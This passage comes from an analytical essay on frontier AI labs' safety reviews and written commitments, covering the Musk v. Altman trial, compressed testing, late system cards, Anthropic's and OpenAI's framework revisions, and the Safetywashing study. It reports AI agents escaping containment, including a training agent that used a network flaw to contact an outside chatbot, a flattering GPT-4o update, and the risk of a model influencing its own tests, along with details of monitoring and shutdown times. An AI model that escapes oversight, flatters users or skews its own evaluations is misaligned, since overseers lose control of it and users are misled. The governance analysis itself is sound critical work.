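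Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that one of the company's independent directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also reports that, around the same time, Altman told the directors that the Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

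Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, said in a video deposition that she had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's nonprofit structure, but that it depended on the leadership keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. When directors learn of a missed review only by chance, they can't tell how many others there were.

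### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, is harder to settle. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo alleged that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The evidence for the second allegation is better than for the first.

According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not have to go before the Safety Board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. If this account is right, Altman misreported the advice, though he may have misunderstood it. The model may still have been reviewed before release, since Murati's question could have prompted a review.

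The trial produced less evidence on this point than the headlines suggested. Molo put the allegation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts, as Piedmont Exedra's report makes clear. His opinion explains why a false statement about a review would matter, but it is not evidence that Altman made one.

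In video testimony about Altman's honesty more generally, Murati said he had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying", and that Toner spoke of a pattern that included resistance to board oversight. Sutskever later signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

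Altman rejected this picture of him, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Several of his close colleagues disagreed under oath, which makes Hagey's account more plausible. Still, a general reputation can't establish what he said about one model. The messages between Altman, Murati and the lawyer would be much better evidence, together with the Safety Board's record of what it examined and when.

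There may also have been a good reason to exempt GPT-4 Turbo, if it could do little that GPT-4 couldn't. A lab that repeats every test after every small change wastes time its testers could spend on new dangers. But the reviewers, or at least someone other than the person who wants to launch, should decide what counts as a small change.

### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk's side said it would appeal. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in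 Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The jury did not decide whether Savitt was right about that, or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. It found that Musk had known of the company's restructuring plans by 2021, which put his 2024 lawsuit outside a three-year limit, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). That finding can't show whether Campbell, McCauley or Murati told the truth about later events. Microsoft's test in India took place in 2022, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in 2023.

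Even a verdict on the merits would have left much of the safety evidence unresolved. Musk's claims concerned breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes the judge's warning to the lawyers early in the trial: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." The jury could have decided whether OpenAI broke a promise to its donors without deciding whether it reviewed its models properly.

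The testimony is still valuable because witnesses gave it under oath and the other side could challenge it. But several witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and Musk's lawyers were choosing evidence to help a direct competitor. Altman had his position at OpenAI to protect. Statements that hurt the speaker's own side, such as Campbell's about xAI, are probably the most reliable.

### From six months to less than a week

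The trial looked mostly at events before 2024. By then OpenAI had written its first Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was an early test of the new process. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but the company did not dispute that the schedule was tight. A spokesperson said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team said that staff had completed the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

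OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. Eight days later, in a statement for the AI summit in Seoul, it said that it evaluated model safety before release, "internally and externally", and listed this first among ten safety practices. On the Post's evidence, the tests took place, so the statement was true. But a reader would have assumed that the results could change the launch, and the party invitation is a sign that managers expected the launch to go ahead regardless.

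In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI later explained that it went ahead because its numerical tests looked good and users in a trial liked the update. It withdrew the update within days, admitted that the launch had been a mistake, and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block future launches. OpenAI's account is unusually good evidence because the company was describing its own mistake. It also shows that a review can fail without deadline pressure if managers trust good test results more than testers' concerns.

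The same month, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model trained to reason through problems, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Testers may now find those abilities within a week because they know what to look for, but they could miss new ones that nobody has thought to look for. Sources also said that the company often tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

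Days after that report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. The TechCrunch article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) described the revision as a sign of growing competitive pressure to release models quickly, and reported that critics were already accusing OpenAI of lowering its standards.

### When the safety report comes late

Outsiders rarely learn how many days a review took, but they can see when a lab publishes its system card. A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late. Staff may have finished them and still be writing. But until the card appears, customers are using a model whose risks they can't read about, and critics can't object in time to affect the launch. The companies' own publication dates show that this has happened at several labs:

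| Model | Company | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | OpenAI | May 2024 | August 2024 | About 12 weeks |
| **Deep research** | OpenAI | Early February 2025 | Late February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | Google | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| **GPT-4.1** | OpenAI | April 2025 | None | – |
| **Grok 4** | xAI | July 2025 | August 2025 | About 6 weeks |

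OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. Google said that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, although people could use it for free within days. Both explanations put the release in a category with lighter requirements, much as Altman allegedly did with GPT-4 Turbo. Google's explanation is weaker because "experimental" describes how finished a product is, and an unfinished model can still be dangerous. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international safety commitments over the release.

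xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report at all, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. At the trial the following spring, Savitt asked Musk whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Musk answered, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He had argued that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe, and later acknowledged that xAI was itself for-profit. Campbell's guess that OpenAI had the better safety approach fits the publishing record for 2025, though OpenAI's own record was poor.

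Meta published a model card the day it released Llama 4, in April 2025. The card listed severe risks that Meta had assessed but gave few results. Review before release is especially important for Llama models because people can download them and run them on their own computers, so Meta can't recall one if a later test finds a problem.

Anthropic has generally published its system cards at launch, but it has also run short of time. In October 2024, it acknowledged that it had finished one set of tests three days later than its policy required, a small lapse. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed a more worrying problem, in which staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software they were testing it with. Anthropic itself noted the risk that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own results. The company deserves credit for publishing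 this, and the disclosure shows that a timely, careful report can still describe a rushed review.

### Faster tests and later reviews

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency part of this defence is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because the length of a test is a crude measure of its quality. The AI Security Institute worked for months on the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into within a day, so counting only the hours of testing would leave out nearly all of the work. A lab that prepares its tests before it has a model can learn a lot in a few days.

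Preparation helps only with dangers that the lab has foreseen. Automated tests are best at producing scores, and the flattering version of GPT-4o scored well. People still need time to use a model, notice something odd and work out whether it matters. The defence also doesn't justify relying on tests of earlier versions of a model, because further training can change its behaviour. A lab could address this by repeating its automated tests on the final version, which should take little time if the tests are as fast as the lab says.

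Companies also argue that review continues after launch, when they can watch how people use a model and add safeguards. This worked tolerably well for the flattering update, because the harm was gradual and OpenAI could withdraw the update, but it would work badly for a model that gave someone the missing step in making a weapon. A company that relies on later review should be able to say which harms it could reverse and how quickly it would notice them. Otherwise, its promise to keep monitoring may only mean that it wanted to launch before it had finished testing.

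### A review before each stage

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a review before public launch could not have caught it. OpenAI responded by moving some of its safety checks earlier.

OpenAI set out the new arrangements on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the document, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

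During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on a model's good behaviour, and depends mainly on keeping it away from the internet and watching what it does. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Before allowing this use, the company tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. It also replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model would behave. Before public release, it runs more safety tests and publishes a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers and re-examines the warnings that came up during staff use.

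This goes further than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May, which applied the company's risk process to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model would evade human oversight. Reviewing a model before staff use it is a real improvement, because reviewers can find problems when no customer is waiting and no launch is scheduled.

However, some of the pressure will move inside the company, where staff want the strongest model because it speeds up their own work, including work on the next model. Delaying internal use by two weeks might reduce OpenAI's lead more than delaying a product by the same amount. According to the Japanese report, the Safety Advisory Group also "may" check the decisions at each stage, which is a weaker role than having to approve them. The board committee that Kolter chairs oversees the process, and its requests for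 delay are probably the best place to look for evidence that a review has changed a deployment date.

The new reviews also leave the first stage partly uncovered, since the July break-in happened before a model would have reached any of them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, addresses this gap. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those engineers make for a nuclear plant or an aircraft. OpenAI calls that standard "an aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries. Until they can, the company could produce the documentation on schedule without learning whether the run was safe, which is the means-ends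 decoupling that Ali and colleagues described.

OpenAI has shown that it will stop work after an accident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. It halted reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. A pause in September followed another escape, in which an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's systems now halt a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. In less clear-cut cases a person still has to order the stop, after which OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within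 35 seconds.

Unlike these pauses, a review is supposed to stop a model before anything has gone wrong, when the danger is still uncertain but the drawbacks of waiting are clear. Outsiders may soon be able to see more of how reviews work in practice. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. OpenAI has set rules for settling disputes with them and for what they can publish. The assessors would be well placed to report how many days a model's reviewers asked for and how many they got.

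## Written commitments and what happens when they bind

A review can hold back a model only if the company has to act on what the reviewers find. Safety frameworks are meant to create that obligation. The company writes the rules before any launch depends on them, which should make it harder for managers to argue for an exception later, but the company can still change the rules.

### From threshold to halt

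Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is still one of the clearest descriptions of how such a framework should work. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, such as one that killed thousands of people, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

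Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. The tests had to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. If the danger began at 60 units, the warning would come at 10. If a model was tested just before it reached 10, Anthropic would test it again at about 40 and get the warning before training reached 60.

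If the safeguards were ready when a warning came, Anthropic could switch them on and keep training. Otherwise, it would pause and check whether its tests had been too sensitive. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If training had already gone past the threshold, the company would lock down the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and consider deleting them. Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model only after experts had tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

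### Where judgement comes in

A threshold describes an ability in words, and a model can come close to fitting that description for a long time. In its announcement of the February 2026 policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

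The company also runs most of the tests and interprets the results. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board before going ahead but did not need its permission. They could also approve faster or simpler interim measures if they judged these equally protective. But if the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as above it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that it needed them.

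Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, gives the best testimony about how these judgements feel from inside. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explained that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a unilateral pause and done the company great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, though he is hardly a neutral judge. His account reveals a general weakness in strict frameworks, which is that outsiders should trust a company less to make a finding the more that finding would harm it.

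One remedy is to keep the strict rule and have someone outside the company make the finding. Anthropic mostly chose instead to make the consequences of the finding less severe. GovAI complains that the company will still be "grading its own homework" under the new policy, since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports.

Finally, the company can change the text. Anthropic's board has to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company. But the company doesn't have to tell the public about a change before the day it takes effect.

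### How the promise to pause changed

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing or delaying its models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety rules. It presented this as a promise that didn't depend on anyone else. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said of the rules that "we are unilaterally adopting" them, and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

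Under the original policy, Anthropic would also ignore the risk from other companies' language models when it measured the risk from its own. According to a footnote, the fact that other models posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The company could imagine substantially loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it, and even then it would consult governments first.

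Anthropic widened this exception in the second version, in October 2024. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic went further and stopped promising to meet the higher standards. It published them as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

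| | September 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards aren't ready** | Pause training or delay release | Use interim measures, or restrict the model and pause training of stronger ones | No general promise to pause |
| **If a rival is less careful** | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if the rival passes a threshold without them | The highest standards apply only if rivals also meet them, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
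| **Higher safety levels** | Define each one before training models at the level below | Promise dropped in March 2025 | Argue that the risk is low, with no fixed list of safeguards |
| **Reports to the public** | Test results where possible | Reports on abilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable, and this promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the danger is contained, in which case Anthropic would have to match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and even one serious competitor is careless, which is the situation in which people most worry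 about a race.

The new policy also keeps some unconditional promises. Anthropic has not lowered its existing protections, and it commits to maintaining the ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. The policy now also covers the risk that a model might sabotage the company's own work, and the company's risk reports cover some models that only staff use. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' AI is dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This gives the board more say over such decisions than it had in 2025.

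### Earlier revisions and the models that followed

If Anthropic relaxed a rule just before a model would have triggered it, that would suggest the company was backing away from its commitment. Two of the three revisions before 2026 at least partly fit that description.

Anthropic's October 2024 revision is the hardest to interpret. The company had decided that the self-copying abilities in its original threshold didn't need ASL-3 protection, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. A week later it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under ASL-2. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that model would have triggered the old threshold.

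The case against the March 2025 revision is stronger. When Anthropic announced the original policy, it said of its ASL-4 measures that "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels. Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protection, without having written the ASL-4 measures. This would have been a breach under the rule it had removed. The revision did add new thresholds above ASL-3, so Anthropic had done some of the promised work, but in February 2026 it still described its higher safety levels as "largely undefined".

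Anthropic made its third revision on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 security had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have access to the systems that handle the weights, or can request it. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a public model's safeguards. That argument may be right, but Karnofsky later wrote that some colleagues had understood ASL-3 to include protection against such insiders, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time they had. Anthropic probably couldn't have met the requirement when it was due to apply a week later, so outsiders have reason to suspect that this is why it decided the requirement was unnecessary.

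No single model seems to have prompted the February 2026 rewrite. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. But he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next costly thresholds within two years, and that the last possible moment for a change "could be relatively soon". Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and published another version on 8 July.

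Anthropic releases models so often that almost any revision to its framework will come shortly before a release. The April and May dates are therefore not suspicious in themselves, even though Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. A revision matters if the text it changed would have restricted the model that followed, and readers can check this in the marked-up copies Anthropic publishes of its spring revisions. The February version had no threshold for hacking, the danger for which Anthropic held Mythos back six weeks later. If that was still true in April, the framework did not require Anthropic's most visible act of restraint that year.

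### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that one company can't make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together. But the ambiguous test results made the public case weak, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky thinks pausing on such evidence would look like crying wolf.

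He also doubts that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma that the companies could escape by slowing down together. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, a promise to stop first wouldn't lead the companies to slow down together, even if Anthropic kept it.

The old policy did change what Anthropic built, which is a point in favour of written rules. By Karnofsky's account, the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very like it. Researchers prioritised the filters that block such requests because the policy required robust protection, and staff in many departments had to help install the filters, handle complaints about them and decide who could be exempt. The urgency disappeared for ASL-4. Its goals were so far out of reach that staff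 could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon. Karnofsky concluded that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

Critics mainly complain that people had relied on the promise. A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled being told by Anthropic employees, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and couldn't recall encountering such promises himself. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The company's statements from 2023 support the critics, since they made the commitment to pause sound firm and unilateral.

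The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2026. Its author thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the commitment, and doesn't think the company should pause merely because it once said it would. The essay objects that Anthropic gained support from people who trusted the rules to hold, and argues that it should stop calling its intentions "commitments". It recalls that Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, once predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That distinction is accurate, but an outsider deciding whether to trust the company in 2023 could easily have missed it.

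GovAI's reviewers disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and that it was better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. The organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic unsafe also cited the change.

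Some commenters pointed to a conflict of interest. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Karnofsky stands to gain through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The conflict doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason to trust his assurance that the changes were right on the merits less than his disclosures that help Anthropic's critics, including the pressure on its risk assessments.

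### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI added its own exception to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

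OpenAI's clause drew headlines about falling standards, but Anthropic had adopted a similar one six months earlier. OpenAI's is stricter in one respect, because Anthropic could lower its safeguards when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard would meet it. The main limit is therefore that OpenAI must itself judge that lowering its safeguards would add little risk. If four companies each lower their safeguards because a fifth did, each can say that it added little risk, though together they may have added a lot.

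OpenAI made this change before it had treated any model as High for biological danger. It first did so three months later, in July 2025, and applied the safeguards the framework called for, even though it wasn't certain that the model had reached the threshold. That is some evidence that the revised rules still bound the company.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. The same month, it warned that its Astra model might reach Critical, a level no OpenAI model had reached before. The April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company was therefore preparing to rewrite this rule just as the rule might apply for the first time.

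OpenAI also had a good reason to rewrite its framework, because rules written mostly around release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical and delayed some of its work, which it would have had less reason to do if it only wanted to escape the rule. It later began reviewing models before staff use them, which extends the checks to an earlier stage. Whether the rewrite as a whole strengthens the framework depends largely on whether OpenAI remains obliged to stop when a Critical model lacks adequate safeguards.

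Google DeepMind moved towards industry-wide recommendations before Anthropic did. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Google had less to retract because it had never emphasized a promise to pause as much as Anthropic had.

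xAI shows that a precise threshold isn't necessarily a demanding one. In its August 2025 framework, the company set a numerical limit for releasing a model: it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can check this, and nobody has to argue about what the words mean. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

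### Promises too vague to break

Companies rarely need to revise a vague promise, because it is hard to break. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect the weights and research risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether the companies had kept these promises.

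The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. Two of the researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement arose because some commitments, such as one that asks companies to "advance privacy", are worded so loosely that careful readers can't tell what would count as keeping them.

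| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 47% | Palantir |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 40% | Scale AI |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%. The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37%, but the table uses the paper's item-by-item results, which match the published average. The paper is also inconsistent about the weakest area, the security of model weights, where the average is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which gets zero in one place and full marks in another. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero in this area. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34% on average) and on testing their models by attacking them (35%).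 They did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound (92%), partly because half of them made no models that generate either and received the points automatically.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security that it never described would get zero, though it might have stayed quiet because details could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that companies that make public promises should show how they keep them.

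The same method can also produce scores that are too high. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, and gave credit for constructive steps even if a company did something contradictory elsewhere. OpenAI got full marks for attacking its own models in tests, although the evidence came from a period in which its staff had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Only Google and Inflection, not OpenAI or Anthropic, got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required published evidence of adequate resources or real authority. The study is therefore a better guide to which companies publish information about their practices than to which are safest. It also can't show whether the White House promises changed the companies' conduct, because it doesn't compare what they did with what they would have done anyway.

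### Learning or retreat?

Revision alone proves nothing, because a company that never revised its framework would be applying rules from 2023 to models from 2026. Anthropic said from the start that it would update its policy. One commenter replied to Karnofsky that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove its commitment to stop. Karnofsky had expected from the beginning that the policy would change a lot, as had happened in other new projects he had worked on.

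The timing of a revision does not by itself show whether a company is honestly learning or retreating. People often discover that a rule is badly designed only when they try to follow it, so both kinds of change tend to come when the rule starts to constrain the company. Timing is stronger evidence of retreat when a company changes the exact requirement it was about to miss, as Anthropic appears to have done in March and May 2025. Its February 2026 rewrite came before any known breach, which counts in the company's favour.

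Advance notice matters because it gives other people a chance to object while the company can still change its mind. Anthropic published the rewrite on the day it took effect, and according to the LessWrong essay, the board had approved it only "very recently". A company that was mainly trying to learn could have published a draft and asked its critics for better ways to fix the problems. There was probably time to do this, since Karnofsky had worked on the change for a year.

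The stated reasons should include something the company didn't know when it wrote the rule. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests meets this standard, and so does Karnofsky's account of how the higher thresholds distorted its risk assessments. The argument about reckless competitors doesn't, because Anthropic had considered it in 2023 and rejected it as an excuse. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation weren't a recent discovery either.

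Ambiguity alone doesn't explain the change, because Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty at ASL-3 and responded by adding safeguards, which it could do "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". At the next level, similar uncertainty might have required it to stop, and it removed the requirement. To show how hard the higher levels would be, Anthropic cited the fifth security level defined by the research organisation RAND, which RAND calls "currently not possible", but the next step in Anthropic's policy corresponded to RAND's fourth level. Karnofsky thinks even the fourth level couldn't have been reached in time without something like a pause. If so, the main reason for the change was the burden of such a pause, though Anthropic may still be right that pausing unilaterally would have achieved little.

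It also matters whether the new rule can stop anything, and much of what Anthropic added is disclosure. Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap "not hard commitments", and outsiders must review a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the public version leaves out important information. Karnofsky argues that the old policy always worked through embarrassment, so public goals can still push staff to meet them. He may be right about safeguards that the company can adopt without falling behind. But embarrassment is a weaker restraint when avoiding it means giving up the lead, and missing a roadmap goal is less embarrassing than breaking a promise to pause.

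This evidence suggests that the February rewrite was a retreat from the promise to pause, but that it also reflected some real learning about how to test models and set achievable goals. The rewrite itself is a poor example of safety-washing because Anthropic was open about the retreat. The stronger charge is that, before the rewrite, Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than its leaders turned out to think it was.

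## Capability gains presented as safety gains

Companies also support their safety claims with test scores, which look harder to manipulate than promises. When a lab launches a model, it may report scores showing that the model is more truthful, less biased or better at moral judgement than the last one. These scores can all be accurate, but a model that knows more and reasons better will score higher on almost any test with right answers, including many that researchers label as safety tests. A lab that trained a bigger model and did no new safety work would probably still see some of its safety scores rise.

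Suppose a truthfulness test asks about the common myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model might answer correctly because its developer trained it to be honest, or because it has learned more medicine. The score is the same either way, but a model that has learned more medicine may also know more about poisons. A company that called the model "safer" because of its score would be leaving out that risk.

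### Measuring the overlap

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general ability, a relationship it calls the capabilities correlation. It analysed 27 base models, trained only to predict text, separately from 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. Anyone can download these models.

The researchers began with 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

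Next, they used a method called principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to one number per model. The method chooses a weight for each test. Multiplying a model's 12 scores by their weights and adding up the results gives its capabilities score:

capabilities score = (weight 1 × score 1) + … + (weight 12 × score 12)

The method combines the models' test scores, using the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This combination, called the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models, because a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others.

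Finally, the researchers scored each safety test so that a higher score meant a safer model, and compared the test's ranking of the models with their ranking by capabilities score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, –1 if they are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. As a check, they compared safety scores with the computing power used to train each model, and got similar results for most tests.

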